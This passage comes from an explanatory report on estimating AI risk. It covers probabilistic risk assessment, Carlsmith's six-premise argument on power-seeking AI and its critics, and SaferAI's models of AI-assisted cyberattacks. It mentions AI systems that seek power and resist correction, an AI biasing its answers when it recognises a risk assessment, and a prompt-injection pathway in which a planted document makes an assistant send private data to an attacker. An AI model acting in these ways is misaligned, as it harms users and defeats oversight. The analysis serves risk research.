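The study depended on a fixed design, known components and failure records. The team had drawings of two plants and could trace which pump needed which power supply. Other industries had used the same kinds of valves for decades, so records of their failures existed. It also helped that a large accident could happen only if the fuel melted.

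AI systems meet these conditions only in part. Developers release new versions, retrain old ones and connect models to new tools, so the design changes faster than a three-year study could follow. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can't easily divide a modern AI model into parts with separate functions and failure rates. The model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody has a diagram of its parts that explains it.

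The lack of failure records is the easiest gap to fill. Developers could calculate a failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the number of tasks, but one model's rate might not apply to its successor, whereas a new valve usually resembles the old one.

A harder problem is that much of the concern about AI involves people who deliberately misuse a system, or a system that finds a way around its safeguards, rather than accidental failures like those of a pump. The Reactor Safety Study left sabotage, a similar problem, out of its estimates because the team found no convincing way to estimate its probability. Fault trees could still be useful for estimating how often the ordinary software around a model, such as access controls and monitoring, breaks by accident. They would be much less reliable for estimating how often an intelligent opponent would defeat that software.

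### An adaptation for AI

SaferAI, a non-profit, cites the Reactor Safety Study as the precedent for its models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, have adapted the method for AI systems in general. Their version replaces the plant's list of components with four kinds of "aspect":

- *Capabilities* are what the system can do, such as planning.
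- *Domain knowledge* is what it knows about dangerous subjects, such as biology or computer security.
- *Affordances* are the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access.
- *Impact domains* are the parts of the world where harm occurs, including people, institutions and ecosystems.

For each aspect, assessors ask what harm would become possible if it reached the highest level plausible for that system while the others stayed the same. They consider harm from dangerous tasks the system does well and from its poor performance on useful ones. In more thorough assessments, they also look at pairs of aspects that could be more dangerous together.

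Assessors then describe a *risk pathway*, a chain of steps from an aspect to a harm. In one example, an AI assistant can add outside documents to its store of information, and an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The assistant later retrieves the document while answering a routine question and sends private data to the attacker. Assessors can build such chains forwards, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree.

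For a simple case of misuse, the probability of harm is the product of three terms: the chance that the capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows if they do. Each term is conditional on the one before, so the formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent. The terms are hard to estimate. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors would treat that as partial evidence for one step and adjust it for differences between the test and real use.

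Assessors rate severity and likelihood in broad bands. Severity runs from 1 (marginal) to 6 (a global catastrophe), and likelihood from 0 (rarer than one in a trillion) to 8 (between 1 in 10 and even odds). A table converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. Team members first estimate separately, then discuss large differences and keep the highest estimate they still consider justified.

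The final report card shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects and for the system as a whole. This keeps milder scenarios from diluting the worst one. The reactor study instead added up the probabilities of different sequences. If 20 independent pathways each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the same harm, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 2%, but the report card would show the same risk level as for one pathway. The assessment also counts the scenarios in each band, but adding up their probabilities correctly would require knowing how much the scenarios overlap.

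The method therefore produces documented judgements that other people can inspect and dispute, rather than a measured frequency. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors may not reproduce the same risk levels, and that estimates for unprecedented events are very hard to validate. Their tool was an early spreadsheet version in its first user tests when they described it. Of the improvements still needed, they most emphasise finding and modelling correlated failures across several AI systems.

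## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of catastrophe from power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021), a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, split one route to catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. The result was about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Splitting a harmful outcome into steps or factors, estimating each one and combining the estimates is called *risk-factor decomposition*. The arithmetic is similar to that of a reactor event tree, but reactor engineers could trace most branches to parts with recorded failure rates, and no such records exist for Carlsmith's steps.

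### The six premises

Carlsmith worries that people could lose control of AI systems that seek power because power would help them reach almost any goal. These systems would actively resist people's efforts to correct them, whereas radioactive contamination, he notes, is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

The estimate covers only what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They understand reasonably accurately what they would gain from power over people and their surroundings.

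| Premise | Claim | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070, people will be able to build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
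| High-impact failures | Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power will drastically reduce how good humanity's future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, so the premises don't have to be independent. For example, Carlsmith gives a 65% chance of trillion-dollar damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina) if people can build APS systems, want to, and find safe ones much harder to build than unsafe ones.

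The 5% leaves out catastrophes caused by people using AI to do harm, and those caused by power-seeking systems that don't fit all six premises. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even if there were little incentive to. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such power-seeking scenarios, and describes the 5% as a lower bound.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises, so readers can't tell which part of the argument he now finds more convincing. For example, raising the probability of alignment difficulty from 40% to 80% would double the product, but so would raising the probabilities of both alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 57%.

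### Where the probabilities come from

All six probabilities are Carlsmith's judgements. The 65% for timelines is a personal forecast that draws on expert opinion and research at Open Philanthropy, and he invites readers to replace it with their own. He admits that he has not thought very much about the 95% for the final premise. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

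Carlsmith published numbers because phrases such as "significant risk" are vague, and because numbers make it easier for people to see where they disagree. He doesn't think the premises are precise enough for a prediction market.

Like the ozone models, Carlsmith's argument has a sound rule for combining its parts and an output that describes a harm. It also has an observable intermediate result, trillion-dollar damage, though that would be a very late warning. But it lacks measured laws of change. When chemists revised a rate constant, modellers could calculate how much the ozone forecast should move. If a new experiment finds that models deceive their users twice as often as before, someone has to judge whether and how much to change the 40% for alignment difficulty, because Carlsmith's formula gives no way to calculate it.

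Changing one number can also require changing others. A reader who thinks APS systems are certain to be feasible by 2070 could replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the product to 7.9%. But if those systems arrive early, researchers would have less time to make them safe, so the 40% for alignment difficulty may also be too low.

The premises are more useful for locating disagreements. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions) to estimate them, and Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, published the results. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who considers catastrophe likely, gave quick estimates for the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

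| Premise | Superforecasters (median) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 40% | 90% |
| High-impact failures | 25% | 65% | 95% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 0.2% | 5% | 69% |

The highest product is more than 300 times the lowest. But the superforecasters and Carlsmith largely agree about the chance of trillion-dollar damage, which is about 10% using the superforecasters' medians and 14% using Carlsmith's numbers. Unlike Carlsmith, the superforecasters thought it very unlikely that such damage would lead to permanent disempowerment, and they doubted that disempowerment would necessarily be a catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this final premise as largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record carries less weight. He moved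 only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view, partly because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and their record on long-term questions is less proven.

The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, by the same year. Both answers can be right because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith leaves open whether they differ enough to justify such a gap.

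### Bates's simulation

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, offered prizes for essays that could change its views on AI risk. It estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI was developed, and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would greatly change its plans. Alex Bates, who works in health economics, a field that routinely models uncertain inputs, entered *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). Bates searched two online forums for models that assigned probabilities to the steps leading to catastrophe, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it.

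Bates argued that multiplying single best guesses hides how uncertain each guess is. The essay borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. It works as follows:

1. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using an adapted version of Carlsmith's premises. The survey had no 2070 deadline and asked about catastrophe if AGI is invented, so the timelines premise dropped out. A new step asked for the chance that nobody would deliberately give the AI a catastrophic task.
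2. For each of the six steps, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random.
3. It multiplied the six answers to give one simulated level of risk.
4. It repeated this 5,000 times, which makes the procedure a Monte Carlo simulation.

Multiplying the respondents' average answers gives 18.7%. In the simulation, about half the runs gave a risk below 3%, and only about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the runs.

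The runs cluster at the low end because a product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. Suppose there are only two steps, and respondents are evenly split between 10% and 90% on each. The four possible products are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Three of the four are below 10%, even though their average is 25%, the same result as multiplying the average estimates for the two steps, 50% and 50%.

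The arithmetic mean doesn't fall in this example, and it shouldn't fall in Bates's simulation either. When the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, apart from sampling error. Bates puts the arithmetic mean at perhaps 15%, so most of the drop to 1.6% comes from using a different kind of mean, not from taking uncertainty into account.

The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product, so very small numbers pull it down a long way. This can make it a poor way to average probabilities. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two other coins you flip, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time. Your chance of getting heads is 50%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is 9.9%. By the same reasoning, the chance of tails would also be 9.9%, so the two chances would add up to about 20% instead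 of 100%.

Bates responded that the essay had actually averaged odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. This gives the right answer in the coin example, where the geometric mean of 99:1 and 1:99 is 1:1, or 50%, but not in less symmetrical cases. Suppose you are equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Your overall chance of winning is 25%, so you would gain $5 on average and should take the bet. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a 9% chance, which would imply an average loss of $11.

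Forecasters have reasons to use the geometric mean of odds when they pool several people's estimates of the same thing. But each of the 5,000 products can combine the answers of six people, including people who would reject each other's reasons, so the products are not estimates that anybody made. Mixing the answers also removes any correlation between the steps, and Bates concedes that the method is very brittle when the steps are correlated. In the two-step example, if the two answers were always both high or both low, the average product would be 41% instead of 25%.

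Bates cares less about the 1.6% than about the spread, and concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. This treats differences between respondents as differences between possible worlds. How spread out those worlds look depends on how the uncertainty is described. A 10% risk could be an even chance of a 19% risk or a 1% risk, or it could be a one-in-ten chance of a 99.1% risk and a nine-in-ten chance of a 0.1% risk. Both average 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 4.6% for the first description and 0.3% for the second.

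The 14 survey respondents who considered themselves experts gave answers similar to the whole group's on most steps. However, they put the probability that a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity at 76%, compared with 57% for the whole group. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most about this step. Bates recommends more research on whether people could contain a misbehaving AI.

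### The multiple stage fallacy

Bates thought analysts had overestimated the risk by ignoring uncertainty. Other critics think multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the risk look too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, named this problem during the 2016 US presidential primaries.

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* discusses a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump then cleared the first four. By Silver's numbers, he had a 25% chance of clearing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low initial estimate may have been reasonable, but argues that Silver was wrong to ignore, when estimating the later hurdles, that clearing the earlier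 ones would be evidence of Trump's strength as a candidate.

According to Yudkowsky, people who multiply stages tend to make three errors:

- They don't adjust the later probabilities enough. Even people who know that each stage assumes the earlier ones find it hard to imagine how much they would have changed their minds by then.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so some of the listed stages may not be necessary.
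- They avoid extreme probabilities. If every stage gets a moderate number, adding more stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

Yudkowsky cites Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics is to work as an especially bad case. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because he considered them much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy.

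Soares applies the charge to Carlsmith, arguing that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%. Multiplying six such steps gives 1.6%, while multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps. If the first few premises turned out to be true, whatever made them true would probably make the later ones likely too.

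Carlsmith anticipated some of this criticism. The 2021 report includes a version with only three premises, to which he gives probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product is again about 5%. This is weak evidence against the criticism because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent and had become used to thinking in terms of six premises.

Carlsmith's main reply to Soares is that some claims really do require many things to happen. For example, a forecaster should multiply several very small probabilities to estimate the chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats them. The forecaster must choose steps that match how the event would really happen. Carlsmith thinks that AI catastrophe involves at least three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives, that making it safe is hard, and that people fail. He also doubts that scenarios outside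 his premises account for more than half the risk. But he agreed that trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment might be more closely linked than his numbers implied, and he was considering changing the disempowerment premise.

Some evidence comes from people who estimated both the steps and the outcome:

| Group | Product of the steps | Direct estimate of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 1% |
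| Bates's respondents | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Experts among Bates's respondents | 29.6% | 39.1% |

The product is lower each time, as we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. Part of the difference may arise because multiplying a group's medians or averages is not the same as multiplying each person's answers and then summarising the results. The comparison also doesn't show which column is nearer the truth. As Carlsmith points out, someone who estimates the outcome directly may forget how many things have to happen first.

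*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, in which forecasters list many separate routes to an outcome, overestimate the probability of each, and add them up. If ten routes each have a true probability of 1% and a forecaster gives each of them 3%, the total comes to 30% instead of about 10%. Few people would object to any single 3%. People rarely do this addition explicitly, but they may make the same mistake informally when they argue that catastrophe is likely because it could happen in so many ways.

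Soares proposed listing what humanity needs in order to survive, rather than what a catastrophe requires. He supposed, for illustration, that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that the illustration depends on survival requiring all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years of preparation, for example, so the chance of survival should be higher than the product. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland raises the related concern that Carlsmith's premises encourage people to think about avoiding catastrophe, when the real goal is to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

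### Survival stories

A group of philosophers made a more systematic attempt to start from survival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could avoid destruction by AI:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
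- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable systems that have destructive goals.

They treat these as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. To find the probability of destruction, they multiply the chance that a technical plateau fails to occur, the chance that a cultural plateau then fails as well, and so on through the four layers. They work through the results for several imaginary people, whose estimates for each layer assume that the earlier ones have failed:

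| Outlook | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

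The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each layer. Because these differences multiply, the pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strongly optimistic view because they think each layer has serious problems. For example, a ban would need the cooperation of countries and companies that each benefit from breaking it. They conclude that the risk is significant, perhaps at least 5%. Anyone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of success would still need to be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would succeed to estimate the risk at 5% or less.

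That argument usefully makes optimists explain what they expect to go right. Its probabilities are still opinions, like Carlsmith's, and the arithmetic is almost the same. Carlsmith's premises can also be read as layers of protection, since his catastrophe doesn't happen if any one of them is false. But overlooked possibilities bias the two methods in opposite directions. Carlsmith's product is too low because it leaves out unlisted routes to catastrophe. The survival-story calculation assumes that humanity is destroyed whenever all the listed layers fail, so an unlisted way of surviving makes the result too high. If the moderate optimist had overlooked a fifth layer with a 20% chance of success, the correct figure would be 5% instead of 6.25%.

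In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung describes a survival story that the four layers fit badly. Many superhuman AI systems might exist, some with goals that conflict with ours, and none of them could take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues had counted stable conflict between AI systems as an unusual form of oversight. Dung objects that categorizing a scenario doesn't affect the estimate unless people think about that scenario when they choose the number. A catch-all category for other ways of surviving has the same weakness, because people can't judge the probability of scenarios they haven't imagined.

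Dung therefore recommends using both methods, with Carlsmith's kind of argument giving a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe and survival stories giving an upper bound. If someone's lower bound exceeds their upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This consistency check is helpful, but the bounds hold only if the individual probabilities are accurate. Carlsmith's total could be too low because it omits a route to catastrophe or too high because it overestimates the probability of a listed step, and nobody knows which error is larger.

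The two published estimates can't be compared directly. Carlsmith estimates the probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, and the catastrophes they count don't include a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people free to run their own lives. To compare them, someone would have to estimate both risks for the same outcome and period.

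### MTAIR's map of the debate

A single chain of premises can't easily show that one underlying question affects several steps. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to solve this by mapping the debate as a network. Its members started from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. They expanded it by reviewing the literature and consulting experts. Their summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), sets out the main hypotheses about catastrophic risk and how they relate.

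An invented example shows what a network can add. Suppose there is an even chance that governments will respond competently to dangerous AI. If they do, the chance of a major failure is 20%, and the chance that a failure leads to disempowerment is 10%. If they don't, the chances are 80% and 70%. Averaging each step separately gives 50% for a major failure and 40% for disempowerment after one, which multiply to 20%. Following each branch separately gives 2% with competent governments and 56% without, for an average of 29%. The first calculation is too low because a major failure is evidence that governments did not respond competently. A forecaster using Carlsmith's format could get the right answer only by realising that the chance of disempowerment after a failure should be 58%, not 40%, whereas network software makes that adjustment automatically.

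This does require more inputs. A yes-or-no hypothesis that depends on three others needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of answers, and a hypothesis that depends on five needs 32. For many combinations, experts would have to imagine very specific circumstances they have never considered. Carlsmith's chain needs only six probabilities because it leaves out what happens when a premise is false.

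MTAIR produced an initial software version that could take in probability estimates, but no accepted set of estimates and no overall probability of catastrophe. Later in 2022, Bates described the survey of 42 people as a stopgap until MTAIR could provide definitive numbers. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a later thesis, still uses Carlsmith's six premises as its main example and argues for automating MTAIR's approach. Automation could make such networks faster to build, but their inputs would still be experts' opinions rather than measurements.

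## SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI has built nine models that convert an AI system's scores on hacking tests into expected damage from cyberattacks, in dollars per year. Unlike Carlsmith's premises and MTAIR's network, they provide a way to calculate how a new test result should change the estimate of harm. They are the most complete published attempt to estimate harm from test results. But most of the numbers linking scores to damage are judgements, and for eight of the nine models an AI system made those judgements instead of experts.

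Some of the demand for such models comes from regulation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers who sign it to use "state of the art" methods to model the largest risks from their most advanced systems, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code doesn't define "state of the art", and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what it should mean.

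Most AI developers test whether a system has reached some level of dangerous capability and add safeguards if it has. Developers who do this can't tell how much harm the safeguards prevent, because they never estimated the harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) contrast this with aviation, where US rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They want AI developers to be able to make similar claims, such as that they are 90% confident a model with a given test score would cause more than $1 billion of expected damage a year.

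Touzet and colleagues compared five industries: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine firm guarantees against the worst events with probability estimates for the rest. Nobody can yet give firm guarantees about AI models whose inner workings they don't understand, so AI safety would have to rely more on probability estimates. Touzet and colleagues sketch one arrangement in which regulators would require developers to model their risks and independent experts would audit the results. Regulators would then compare the results with a limit on acceptable risk before certifying a system.

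### Nine scenarios and four factors

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's six-step method to hacking.

The team first chose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. They kept nine of the 560 combinations their categories allowed, with advice from four cybersecurity experts, and favoured attacks that were already common and that AI seemed likely to make easier. Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, to test whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger organisations.

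In the second step, the team split each scenario into four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Separating the first two factors matters because AI could increase the number of attacks either by attracting new attackers or by letting existing ones work faster.

The team then divided the chance of success into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics". Three of these are initial access (getting into a network), privilege escalation (gaining more control over a computer) and lateral movement (spreading to other computers). An attack succeeds only if every stage in the scenario succeeds, so the model multiplies their probabilities. When any one of several techniques would complete a stage, the stage fails only if they all fail, as with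 the two power sources in the reactor study's fault tree.

Experts find narrow questions easier to answer. But to split a stage into specific techniques, the modeller has to list the ways an attacker might succeed, and may miss some. Experts may also imagine different techniques when they answer, so their combined estimates describe an attack nobody would carry out. The team therefore stopped splitting a stage when doing so would add more error than it removed.

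The third step is to estimate each factor for attackers who have no useful help from AI. For this baseline, the team used case studies, government and police statistics, and security companies' reports. Most of the data came from the previous two or three years, before attackers had widely adopted AI. The records are incomplete because attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

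A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test the review process, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch large errors, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were accurate.

### From test scores to risk factors

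The fourth step is to choose measurements that indicate how much AI would help an attacker. This help is called *uplift*: the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in the number of attempts, that comes from using AI. Out of more than 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), Murray and colleagues chose two:

- *Cybench* contains 40 hacking puzzles. The time that the fastest human team took to solve each one serves as a measure of its difficulty.
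- *BountyBench* contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. The AI has to detect, exploit or fix them.

The team matched each factor that AI might change with one of the two benchmarks, but the match is sometimes poor. For example, some of the scenarios depend on tricking an employee into clicking a link, and neither benchmark tests that ability.

The results cover three levels of AI capability. The baseline assumes that AI gives no useful help. The late-2025 level, now a year out of date, uses the best scores at the time, which were 55% on Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% on BountyBench for a version of OpenAI's Codex. The third level, "saturated", represents a hypothetical AI that can do all the tasks in both benchmarks.

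No experiment has measured how these scores relate to the success of real attacks, so the fifth step relies on *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from experts. The experts considered an AI that could reliably solve a given benchmark task and all easier ones, but would usually fail at harder ones. They then estimated, for instance, the probability that a given type of attacker with full access to that AI would complete a given stage.

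The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine accepted. Each expert first answered alone, then joined a discussion led by superforecasters, and then gave revised answers. For every question they provided a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, a single scenario could require 50 such answers in each round. The process took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so human experts did it for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. (Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays.)

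The experts' answers give a curve for each factor, showing how it changes as AI improves. When a new AI system gets a higher score, the model uses these curves to immediately give a new damage estimate. The curves serve the same purpose as the rate constants in the ozone models, but chemists had measured those constants, while SaferAI's curves are based on nine experts' judgments of what a higher score would mean.

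For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts with five professional profiles, such as an experienced member of a "red team" (a group that attacks an organisation's systems to test them). One human expert then checked all the estimates for implausible values.

The sixth step combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, which records how the factors depend on the benchmark scores and on each other. The team fitted a probability distribution to each expert's best guess and range for each factor, then ran the network as a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values.

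Each run of SaferAI's simulation uses one expert's answers, whereas Bates's mixed answers from different people. SaferAI's method therefore preserves the link between answers when an expert is pessimistic about several factors. SaferAI also reports its main results as arithmetic means, which avoids the problem with Bates's geometric mean.

### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an attack has three stages, which succeed 50%, 40% and 50% of the time without AI. The whole attack then succeeds 10% of the time. With AI, the stages succeed 60%, 50% and 50% of the time, and the whole attack succeeds 15% of the time.

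| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 times |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% | 1.5 times |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 times |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $270 million | 2.7 times |

None of the factors rises by more than half, but the total almost triples.

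Murray and colleagues also divide the increase among the model's factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a total fairly among its contributors. When the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its change. The higher chance of success accounts for about 41% of the increase, the extra attempts for 22%, and the other two factors for 18% each.

The stages show the bottlenecks, where attacks are most likely to fail. The second stage is the biggest bottleneck without AI, but with AI it is no harder than the third, so a company that had put most of its effort into defending the second stage might want to strengthen the third as well.

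### What the models found

The nine models give expected damage in dollars at each level of capability, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the comparisons more informative. In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the late-2025 level increased expected damage:

| Attack | Attacker | Expected damage with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | Amateur with up to $1,000 | Rises the most, relative to baseline |
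| Data theft and extortion | One to three people with about $10,000 | Rises |
| Stealing passwords to sell | One to three people with about $10,000 | Rises |
| Flooding websites with traffic | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Rises |
| Ransomware, smaller company | About ten professionals with about $1 million | Rises |
| Ransomware, large company | About ten professionals with about $1 million | Falls |
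| Sabotage of a smaller power network | Leading hacking institution | Rises |
| Sabotage of a large power network | Leading hacking institution | Rises |
| Espionage | Top-priority state operation | Falls |

The estimates rose much further at the saturated level. No single factor explained the increases across the nine scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. According to the simulated experts, more attempts would raise the risk of arrest and require infrastructure that attackers would lack. The estimates also showed no consistent difference in how much AI helped amateurs and skilled attackers.

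The two falls are partly a side effect of the method. The simulated experts did argue that AI could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and this lowers the average. For quantities such as damage, the model uses a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline's best guess for the damage from an attack is $500,000, with limits of $100,000 and $3.9 million. The mean is $1 million, because the range extends much further above the best guess than below it. If a simulated expert then raises the best guess to $600,000 but gives limits of $300,000 and $900,000, the mean is only $600,000. The mean damage in the model falls by 40%, even though the expert's higher best guess implies that AI makes a typical attack more damaging.

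In the ransomware scenario that human experts estimated, the bottlenecks changed as AI improved. Without AI, privilege escalation held attackers back more than lateral movement did. At the late-2025 level, lateral movement held them back more, because AI had made privilege escalation much easier but lateral movement only slightly easier. Initial access was the second-largest bottleneck both without AI and at the late-2025 level, but became relatively less important at the saturated level.

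The models gave little support to the idea that AI lets attackers move up to larger targets. In the two ransomware models, the number of attackers targeting smaller companies rose, but the number targeting large ones hardly changed. In the two power-network models, more attackers went after large targets as AI improved, but successful attacks increased more against small ones.

In almost every scenario, the estimates became more uncertain as the AI's capability increased. When human experts estimated the ransomware scenario, a minority of simulation runs produced losses so large that the average was higher than three quarters of the results. The experts had some experience of what AI could do in 2025 but had to guess what a much better system would allow.

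The experts' estimates also rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. This may be because experts can infer more about real attacks from performance on real software flaws than from performance on puzzles. Or the five tasks chosen from BountyBench may have covered a wider range of difficulty, in which case the steeper rise isn't evidence that BountyBench is the better guide.

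### Human and simulated experts

Human and simulated experts can be compared only on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the humans'.

These gaps compound because the formula multiplies three quantities. If a simulated expert's estimate of each is half the human figure, the resulting damage estimate is one eighth as large. In the full model, human experts predicted much larger increases in damage than simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. If the human experts are right, the other eight models probably understate the effect of AI.

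Nobody knows whether the human experts' estimates are accurate. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as people should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was only a third as high. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

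The simulated experts made different mistakes. They sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though their instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones. They also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same AI model with different profiles. A second round of estimates didn't improve the results, although discussion usually helps human experts.

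Jackson and colleagues worry that using AI models to estimate the danger of AI models is circular. A system that could tell it was taking part in a risk assessment might bias its answers. Policymakers may also trust such estimates less, even if they are as accurate as those of human experts.

### Whether to ask for the parts or the total

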